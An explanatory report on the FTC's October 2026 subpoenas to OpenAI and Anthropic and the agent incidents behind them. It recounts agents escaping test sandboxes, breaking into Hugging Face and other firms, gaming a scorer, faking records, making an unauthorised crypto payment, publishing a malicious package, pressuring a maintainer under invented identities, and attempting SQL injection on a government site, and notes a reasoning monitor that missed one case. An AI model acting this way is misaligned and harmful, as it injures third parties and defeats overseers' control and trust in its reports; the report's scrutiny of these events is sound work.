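# The FTC's October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI agent incidents

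## What did the FTC demand from OpenAI and Anthropic, and when?

On Wednesday 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The agency wanted documents about safety incidents at both companies, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, the Axios article that broke the story the next morning. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas within hours, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that they sought information about potential consumer protection violations. For months beforehand, the companies had been disclosing that their AI agents had entered or probed other people's computer systems, including US government websites. The subpoenas are part of an investigation and did not start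 a lawsuit or establish that anyone broke the law.

### Background

The FTC enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, but it does not license AI models or test them before release. Its authority over OpenAI and Anthropic comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive, even if it has harmed no one, if it involves a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice that misleads no one can still be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

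The subpoenas are formally called civil investigative demands, or CIDs. A CID orders its recipient to hand over documents, answer questions or testify, and the FTC can issue one before it files any lawsuit. Many investigations that begin with CIDs never reach court.

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Asked to reset a server, for example, an agent may log in and do it, where a chatbot would only explain how. Because agents act, developers train and test them in a test environment, or sandbox, which is a closed computer setup meant to keep the agent's actions away from outside systems. The press uses "rogue agent incident" for a case where an agent acted outside what its developer intended or allowed. The term implies nothing about motive and covers both an agent that reached the internet through a badly configured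 network and one that worked its way around a barrier.

### From the summer to 15 October

The best-known of these incidents became public on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody outside the government wrote about an FTC investigation until Wednesday 30 September, when the *New York Post* reported that one was under way. Walker (2026) relayed the *Post*'s story for Axios in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, writing that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was preparing civil investigative demands (CIDs) that would force executives at AI companies to produce records and testify about the safety of their models.

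The same day, an FTC spokesperson told Axios that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks in their products. A spokesperson also confirmed the investigation for the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) but declined to say more. CBS News reported the agency's confirmation in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* shortly after 11 a.m. Eastern time.

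Unnamed officials gave more detail than the spokesperson. In Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior FTC official called the investigation industry-wide and said the agency planned to formally demand information and compel executives to testify. An FTC official also spoke to the news site Semafor, where Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the demands were expected in the coming weeks.

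News outlets received different levels of confirmation. The first version of ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) relied on a single source familiar with the investigation. According to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026), a senior official confirmed the probe to the *Washington Post* only anonymously because the agency had not made it public. When Raw Story published that explanation in mid-afternoon, the FTC's spokesperson had already been confirming the investigation for about four hours.

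The FTC sent the demands on 14 October, exactly two weeks after the forecast that they would go out in the "coming weeks". On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Curi's article appeared at 5:00 a.m. Eastern time the next day. By 9:15 a.m., CBS News had confirmation from the spokesperson, who again gave no further comment.

### What the demands ask for

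Each demand is more than 50 pages long, the person familiar with the matter told Curi. The FTC demanded documents about security incidents and safeguarding practices, marketing materials, and documents setting out the companies' privacy policies.

The 50-page length is a poor guide to how many requests the FTC made, because its demands usually include long definitions and instructions. The four categories are more informative, and they fit the two halves of Section 5, deception and unfairness, rather closely. Lawyers looking for deception would compare marketing materials with incident records to check whether the company was still promising safety or control after it had reason to know better. Safeguarding documents bear more on unfairness, since they would show what precautions the company took, what it considered and rejected, and so whether an injury was avoidable at reasonable cost.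 This reading is an inference from the categories, as the FTC has not explained its theory of the case, if it has settled on one.

The demand for privacy policies may be linked to the agent incidents. In late September, OpenAI revealed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites at least 53 times, after extracting them from a training dataset that included users' prompts (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, SiliconANGLE). Section 5 covers promises about how a company handles personal data, and an incident of this kind would give the agency a reason to examine those promises closely. The demand could also have nothing to do with agents. Deutscher noted that OpenAI launched features in July for answering questions about users' medical records, and suggested that the FTC might be concerned about how the company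 processes health data.

Curi's account does not give the period the demands cover, the deadline for answering, or the incidents they name, if any. It is also unclear whether the two companies received the same requests. Curi describes only requests for documents. A CID can also require written answers, but it is unclear whether these do.

By 15 October, the FTC was also planning further steps. Curi's source said it would later send demands to third-party AI organisations and planned to compel top AI executives to testify about their products. The source did not name the third parties, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is probably one of them. The senior official who spoke to Reuters had already listed METR among the organisations that would face demands, and Capelouto and Gold named it in their headline alongside the two companies.

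It is unclear whether the FTC is investigating METR or only seeking information from it. Reuters' sentence groups METR with "top AI developers", though it is not one. Capelouto and Gold wrote that the agency was investigating METR along with the AI labs. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of the television networks' coverage, has CBS reporting only that the agency planned to request information from METR. CBS's account is safer because it assumes less. METR helped OpenAI investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic later hired it to review incidents involving Anthropic's agents, as Deutscher noted, so it holds evidence that the FTC would want whether or not it suspects METR of anything.

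### Who vouches for what

The FTC has confirmed that it issued the demands, who received them and what their general purpose is, but little more. Nearly everything else the public knows about them comes from one unnamed person.

| Claim | Who stands behind it | Standing on 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | FTC spokesperson, to Axios, AP and CBS on 30 September | Official confirmation |
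| The FTC subpoenaed both companies over potential consumer protection violations | FTC spokesperson, to CBS News | Official confirmation |
| The subpoenas went out on 14 October | Curi, who attributes the date to nobody | One outlet's report |
| Each demand is more than 50 pages long | One person familiar with the matter, to Curi | One unnamed source |
| The demands cover incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies | The same person | One unnamed source |
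| Third-party organisations will receive demands later | The same person; a senior FTC official had named METR to Reuters | Two unnamed sources, though they may overlap |
| Executives will have to testify | The same person; the same senior official, to Reuters | Two unnamed sources, though they may overlap |

The number of articles repeating the contents can overstate how many independent sources there are. CBS News listed safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and credited the list to Axios. Curi's follow-up article on 26 October gave the length as 50 pages, rather than "more than" 50, but it cited no source and linked back to the first article, which remains the only source for the figure.

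Curi's source has a fair record so far. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas on the morning the article appeared, and gave the same purpose the source had described. The source's forecast about testimony also soon proved right. The agency's spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that demands for Anthropic executives to testify had gone out that day. Because the source was right about the existence, purpose and next step of an unannounced action, they probably had good access to it and are probably right about the four categories too. However, a source can know that an agency has issued a demand, and roughly why, without having read 50 pages of it.

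The coverage doesn't include a copy of the FTC's demands, which would settle these points. Curi's article links to the complaint that the state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October, which is a public court record, but it neither links to the FTC's demands nor quotes them. Arguments about the exact wording of the demands therefore have very little evidence to support them at present.

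### When did the investigation begin?

Several accounts say the FTC's investigation began before the disclosure that first raised alarm about AI agents breaking into outside systems. Reuters came close to suggesting the opposite order, in which the companies admitted the break-ins, the public became alarmed and the FTC then opened an investigation. It described the probe as the first official US regulatory action on rogue agents, amid a surge of incidents first reported in July.

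Reports disagree on when the investigation began. CBS News wrote that the agency opened it "this summer", while Capelouto and Gold dated it to "earlier this year". According to the Associated Press, the *New York Post* said it had been under way for months. Walker described it as going on "for weeks" but also as predating OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. Those claims are compatible, but "for weeks" is an unusual way to describe a period that, by 30 September, would have been more than ten weeks long.

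Most of these descriptions can be reconciled. If "this summer" means June or later, and the investigation began before 21 July, then it opened between 1 June and 20 July and was between ten weeks and four months old on 30 September. "Months" and "earlier this year" both fit those dates. "Weeks" fits less well, and the most likely explanation is loose wording.

The accounts differ on when the FTC's investigation began. According to Walker, it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Capelouto and Gold, it began before the OpenAI model went rogue at all. Walker's account leaves open the possibility that the FTC opened its investigation because someone had privately told it about the break-in. Capelouto and Gold's account rules that out, because the break-in had not yet happened.

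Reuters's reporting supports a weaker claim than either. The senior official said that Chairman Ferguson had concerns about the companies before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and that the hack increased the urgency. The official may have meant that staff were already at work or only that Ferguson was uneasy, so the remark does not show that an investigation was open before the hack. Reuters did not report what the concerns were.

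If the break-in did not start the investigation, the public record contains little evidence of what did. According to Deutscher, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that the FTC was planning to examine the effect of ChatGPT and other chatbots on children's mental health. Deutscher listed this and the handling of health data among the matters that might lie behind the probe. Both are guesses about its scope, and a plan reported in September cannot show why the agency acted in June or July. The FTC may also have known of earlier agent incidents that were not public, although none of the coverage reports this.

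According to Deutscher, a source told the *New York Times* that the investigation would review unfair or deceptive practices and would "probably" look at whether rogue agents had harmed consumers. "Probably" would be an odd word to use if rogue agents had prompted the investigation, so it is a small piece of evidence that a broader consumer protection inquiry was already under way when the incidents happened. The request for marketing materials and privacy policies also fits such an inquiry, though an investigation that began with the break-ins might well have asked for the same things.

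The early date should also be treated with caution. Officials speaking to reporters on the day the story broke had reason to prefer it, because an agency that was already investigating looks vigilant rather than as if it were responding to the news. The accounts may not be independent either, since Reuters, Axios and Semafor were all following up the same *New York Post* article on the same day and may have spoken to the same few people. A dated internal authorisation would settle the order of events, but so far the public has only an official's account, which gives no date.

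It seems more likely than not that the FTC had begun looking at the companies before 21 July, and so that the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in did not prompt the investigation. The incidents still explain much of what followed. The senior official said the break-in added urgency, and if Curi's source is right, the FTC's demands included questions about security incidents by mid-October. But if the dates are right, the investigation cannot be entirely a response to rogue agents. It may have a second subject, or an older one, that has little to do with them.

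### What the companies have said

OpenAI and Anthropic have said almost nothing publicly. Neither responded when Walker asked for comment on 30 September, and neither replied immediately to Reuters or the Associated Press. Bot Mutiny reported that neither replied immediately to CBS, and that ABC contacted both companies but published no answer from either. Curi's article of 15 October contains no statement from them.

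That OpenAI and Anthropic "did not immediately respond" tells us little, because Reuters published at 11:21 a.m. on the day the news broke, so they had a few hours at most to reply. Companies under investigation also tend to say as little as they can while their lawyers work out what the agency wants. Neither company has publicly confirmed or disputed the four categories, so there is no company account to compare with the one from Curi's source.

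The only substantive remark came later, when Anthropic told prospective investors that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models. Curi reported the remark on 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its planned share offering. Companies preparing to sell shares have to warn buyers about what might go wrong, and they tend to list many risks, so the remark is not a forecast or an admission. It does show that Anthropic thought an order affecting the models themselves was possible enough to mention.

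## What had the companies' agents done before the demands?

The most serious break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by mid-October 2026 happened while the companies were testing how well their models could hack. In such tests, an agent attacks a mock target with the usual filters against hacking turned off, so that the developer can see the most the model can do. In these cases, the agents escaped the test environment, or someone had left internet access open, and the agents then attacked organisations that had no part in the test.

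### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must build a working attack on it. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a string of secret data. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could all install software packages from a shared server inside OpenAI.

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the trouble back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried to get online through the package server, failed, and left a stray file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board that OpenAI had not planned. By 26 May, agents had used a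 flaw in the server to reach the internet.

OpenAI had several chances to catch this. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the server. An alert the next day led staff to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy agent traffic knocked the server out on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weak points it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

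On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The next day agents got Hugging Face's servers to run their commands, and in under 13 hours they went from limited access on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 of the company's live dataset server instances, collected internal credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also took over a container, an isolated computing environment, rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The customer's application required no login, and the agents used it as a relay to reach Hugging Face. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

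Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and it reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert showed agents tampering with OpenAI's research systems. Investigators following up on the alert found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, compared their findings with Hugging Face's, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the day after.

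OpenAI blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that diverted them. Some ExploitGym tasks appear to have no solution. The set of 898 includes 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI classed the behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend.

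### What the agents were after

The main outside check on that account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

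METR found that the agents turned to Hugging Face for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They already had the answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. They held back because they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. Earlier accounts gave a different motive. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August report still described them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

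The agents broke into another company to get around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put the check in place, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

The investigators also found agents faking parts of their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent had replaced some commands with others, though the cases METR saw were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, not at people.

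METR's evidence about what the agents did and wrote is strong, because METR had the raw transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models. It provides less evidence about OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI set the dates, agreed to the seven questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from the text. The agreement did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the speed of its response. For those, the public has mainly OpenAI's own chronology, which is itself fairly damaging to the company.

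### The sites that outsiders found

Agents also hit private targets other than Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not voluntarily disclose all of them. Agents had been overrunning DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, since mid-May, making more than 15,000 edits. The public learned of it in September from a group of researchers and from Reuters, which reported that OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI replied that it had withheld the case because it resembled ones already disclosed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

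Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had traced the agents to 12 more websites. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. Those requests left one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. Other agents had targeted government sites in the United States and Australia.

These visits were mostly less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but they matter to an investigator because OpenAI's early disclosures were incomplete and outsiders had to supply the missing details.

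### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs. It began on 23 July, found three intrusions within a day and reported them a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a mock company's machine and fetch a hidden piece of data. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

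In one exercise, the mock company shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the mock target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records. In every run, the model worked out that the company was real but continued.

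Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, to get the mock company's systems to download it. Fifteen real systems downloaded it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early on, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged.

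The remaining July disclosure involved an internal research model. When the model could not reach its mock target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application using well-known techniques. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. These transcripts included a fourth intrusion, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model obtained credentials and administrator access, changed settings and read personal information, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a summary of SecurityWeek's coverage. It had first tried to abandon the task but had no way to do so.

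In July, Anthropic described the first three intrusions as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. According to Anthropic, Claude had thought the real systems were fake because its instructions said that nothing was real. Anthropic withdrew that explanation on 9 September, when it disclosed a fourth case, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

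Anthropic changed its explanation after running experiments. Staff restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs without the surrounding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and to recklessness, meaning that it was willing to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm.

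Anthropic had drawn some comfort from the research model's decision to stop, described in the July account. But when staff re-ran that case using the same method, the model kept attacking in most of the repeats, so its stopping the first time may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, as it was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

### The British test

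The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running its own hacking exercise when its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine on 28 July. The data was going through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They shut the exercise down within about an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs. In 10 of them, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

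In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it judged that several cases had come close and that an alert person had prevented it.

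This time AISI had switched on the internet connection deliberately, as it normally did, and not through a misconfiguration, so the agents did not break out of anything. However, they did not have permission to use the connection against third parties.

### How many incidents were there?

OpenAI began publishing individual reports of misbehaviour on 16 September, starting with six cases, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The total had reached 19 a month later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the incidents dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, on 26 June, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and OpenAI did not find out until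 September.

The 19 cases on the page involve misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. Not all of them are break-ins, since some misalignment stays inside the company. In the latest case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses its own test and lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

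Mills (2026) reported a far larger number in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts and some tests in which the company was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the episodes so far are not known to have harmed anyone.

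The number can be this large even if escape attempts are rare. In one set of experiments, where the task could not be solved any other way, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts, and it might be that none of them reached an outside computer.

An episode of this sort is a potential incident. To confirm it, someone has to read the record and establish that the agent acted, that it got through to a real system belonging to someone else, and that nobody had given permission. Few potential incidents are confirmed. After finding its fourth intrusion, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Searches can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did. We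 can therefore use the figure of tens of thousands to judge how much the companies have to check, but it tells us almost nothing about how many outsiders their agents have harmed.

### Bad dispositions or careless testing?

The incidents have two competing explanations. The agents may have bad dispositions, meaning tendencies to cheat or disregard harm that would show up in other settings too, or the companies and their contractors may have run dangerous tests carelessly. The difference matters because the FTC can act only against a company, not a model, and only for what the company did or told people.

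Some evidence suggests that the agents' dispositions contributed to the incidents. METR found from the agents' own words that those attacking Hugging Face recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were inclined to help their peers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time, which suggests that the setting was not the whole explanation. AISI's results are also hard to explain by careless testing alone. Some of its agents had wrong instructions that made the task look unsolvable by fair means, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed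 to solve it properly.

The evidence of carelessness is clearer. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in June but let the test continue, and the company restarted testing the day before agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access without making sure this was true, and never told them which systems were off limits. It has acknowledged that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, and that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The earliest of the July cases went undetected for roughly three months, and the January case for even longer. Members of Congress complained about the three-month delay in a letter from the Office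 of Rep. Casar. AISI similarly admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for older models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

A single contractor, Irregular, built all four of the exercises in which Claude attacked real systems. This suggests that the models alone were not to blame, and that there was a common flaw in how Irregular and Anthropic worked together. Irregular's role does not explain the other incidents, because OpenAI's agents escaped from OpenAI's own research environment and AISI ran its exercise in its own environment. Anthropic has also accepted that it could have checked the connections and monitored the runs itself.

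A model's dispositions are largely the result of what its developer rewarded in training. OpenAI's records include a training exercise in which an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased over the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, had made much the same point in a September essay that Forlini quotes, writing that a scoring program rewards cheating it fails to detect. The evidence against Anthropic is weaker on this point. The company looked for a cause in its training and found no definitive one, and biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

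If the agents had bad dispositions, the companies would still be at fault, but for the training rather than the test environment. Training is harder to fix and harder for an outsider to judge. Both causes seem to have contributed, since the agents needed a way out and also had to be willing to use it on strangers. But a regulator could prove careless testing much more easily, because documents can establish the alerts, dates and decisions involved. Proving bad dispositions would require interpreting what models wrote about their own reasoning, and Anthropic's July report shows how badly that can go.

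### Were these products that people could buy?

Most of the models were not running as products when they attacked, but several were versions of models that the companies sell.

| Incident | Model | Status of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Internal research model, which led the attack | OpenAI never intended to release it |
| Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol, in a smaller role | Commercially available, but tested here with reduced safeguards |
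| Anthropic's July disclosures | Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 | Production models, tested without their hacking filters |
| Anthropic's July disclosures | Internal research model | Used for internal tests |
| Anthropic's September disclosure | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unfinished version of a production model |
| AISI's exercise | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Production models, with hacking filters switched off |

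Both companies argue that the missing safeguards would have made such incidents much less likely. OpenAI reported that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Anthropic calculated that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three intrusions it disclosed in July. The companies ran these tests themselves on incidents they already understood, so the results are better evidence about a repeat of the same attack than about a new one. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated.

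None of the break-ins described here began with a customer using a released agent for ordinary work, and AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Mills' sources said some of the episodes under review had occurred "in the real world", but gave no details that would show whether customers' agents were involved. OpenAI's agents did affect customers, whether or not those agents were ever for sale, because the 53 images they posted on outside websites came from ChatGPT users.

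## What did AI agents do on US government websites?

The agents mostly looked up information, though far more aggressively than a person would. In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents read public data on federal websites, and Anthropic's agents sent 20 visa applications to the State Department and a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Agents that probably belonged to OpenAI also tried and failed to break into an Education Department database. The agencies that have commented reported no exposed private data or damage to their systems.

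Most of the agents were doing everyday tasks, such as finding a statistic or filling in a web form. None of these incidents started in a hacking test, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face. That makes them less serious, but the tasks were also closer to what customers ask agents to do.

The incidents became public over about two weeks, starting with OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, published a longer investigation on 30 September. Anthropic released its report on 9 October, five days before the FTC sent its demands.

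| Agency | Date | Whose agents | Task | Conduct | Outcome | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Summer | OpenAI's | Probably research questions | Read public information on two sites | No sign of a compromise | OpenAI |
| Census Bureau | Summer | OpenAI's | Probably research questions | Accessed public data | No private data exposed | OpenAI |
| Department of Education | 17 June | Probably OpenAI's | A test question about school statistics | More than 200,000 requests and one attempted break-in | Attempt failed | Transluce |
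| Other federal and state agencies | Before late September | Partly unknown | Finding public data | Aggressive probing | No non-public data found | Transluce |
| State Department | One form in May, 19 in August | Anthropic's | Apparently a practice task | Submitted visa applications | None processed | Anthropic |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic's | Inventing and doing tasks on random web pages | Submitted a false homicide tip | Marked as spam | Anthropic |

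### The SEC and the Census Bureau

OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, as well as data from the Census Bureau. The company found the visits while reviewing its agents' behaviour, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). On the SEC sites, OpenAI found no use of the agency's credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, no changes to data or systems, and no evidence of a compromise or vulnerability.

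*OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, an NPR story by Elliott and Huo (2026), reports that the SEC and the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, also said the agents had exposed no private data. Their agreement with OpenAI carries some weight because OpenAI can read its agents' transcripts, while the agencies can check their own server logs.

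It is less clear what the agents did wrong. OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed so far involved routine research, with agents reading public web pages to answer questions and using government sites as authoritative sources. Search agents are meant to read SEC pages for that purpose, so the problem was probably how they did it. Transluce's investigation, which also covers the SEC and the Commerce Department, found that agents used government sites in unintended ways and sometimes broke explicit usage policies.

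OpenAI cautioned that notifying an organisation about unexpected behaviour does not mean that a security incident occurred. OpenAI might be pointing out a design flaw or a weakness that the organisation would want to fix. The number of notices is therefore not a count of break-ins.

OpenAI credited its own review with the discovery, but a Transluce spokesperson told Huamani and Burke that the lab had found new details about some OpenAI agents' activities on government sites and passed them to the company. Both accounts may be true. Which came first matters because OpenAI had withheld the DseWiki case until outsiders exposed it, and a second disclosure under outside pressure would suggest a pattern.

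### The attempted break-in at the Education Department

On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website that publishes civil rights statistics about schools, according to the Transluce report *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). That averages more than two requests a second over a full day.

The agents used as a relay Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request and keeps copies of them. The archive also saved each request and its time, so outsiders could reconstruct the traffic three months later.

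One of the requests was an attempted SQL injection, an old and well-known attack. A website often inserts what a visitor types into a database command. If the software does not keep the two separate, a visitor can change the command by typing database code. The agent asked for a state's figures but added a condition that is always true, which can make a badly built site return every record instead of the one requested.

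In the 40 seconds before the attempted break-in, agents had entered odd values in place of a state's code number. They tried zero, a negative number, implausibly high numbers, two states at once and nothing at all. Cable and colleagues say the purpose is unclear without the agents' reasoning. An agent may have been looking for a quick way to get every state's figures, and then tried an attack that would do the same thing. It may also have been looking for a weak spot from the start.

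The attempt failed, and Cable and colleagues call it rudimentary. Transluce told the Education Department about it on 25 September, 100 days after it happened. The same day, a department spokesperson told the Associated Press that "system operations reviews" had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases".

### How the traffic points to OpenAI

The requests closely match a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of difficult web research questions that Google publishes for testing AI models. The question is which of four southern states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. The agents used the website's codes for that school year, race-based bullying and those four states. In many requests, they tried code numbers in order, apparently to find out what each one stood for.

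This match is good evidence that the agents were trying to answer a research question and had no instruction to hack anything. In principle, they needed only eight figures: the number of counsellors and the number of victims in each state. But the match does little to identify who ran the agents, because anyone testing search agents can use the questions.

A label in the web addresses points more directly to OpenAI. More than 10,000 of the requests, or about one in 20, carried a tag beginning with "oai", a common abbreviation of the company's name. In the example that Cable and colleagues link to, the digits after "oai" match the computer clock time 17 seconds before the archive saved the page. The agent probably added the tag to make each address look new, so that the archive would fetch the page again instead of returning an old copy. If so, the tag wasn't meant to identify the sender.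 Anyone could have added it, but it is hard to see why an impostor would have done so in a Portuguese web archive in June, weeks before the public had heard of OpenAI's runaway agents.

Cable and colleagues add that 99.6% of the tagged requests used a combination of the same three search fields as the DeepSearchQA question, and they take this as a sign that the senders were trying to answer it. But the tagged request they give as an example was for a different year, measure and state from those in the question, so the percentage may show only that the tagged requests used the same part of the website.

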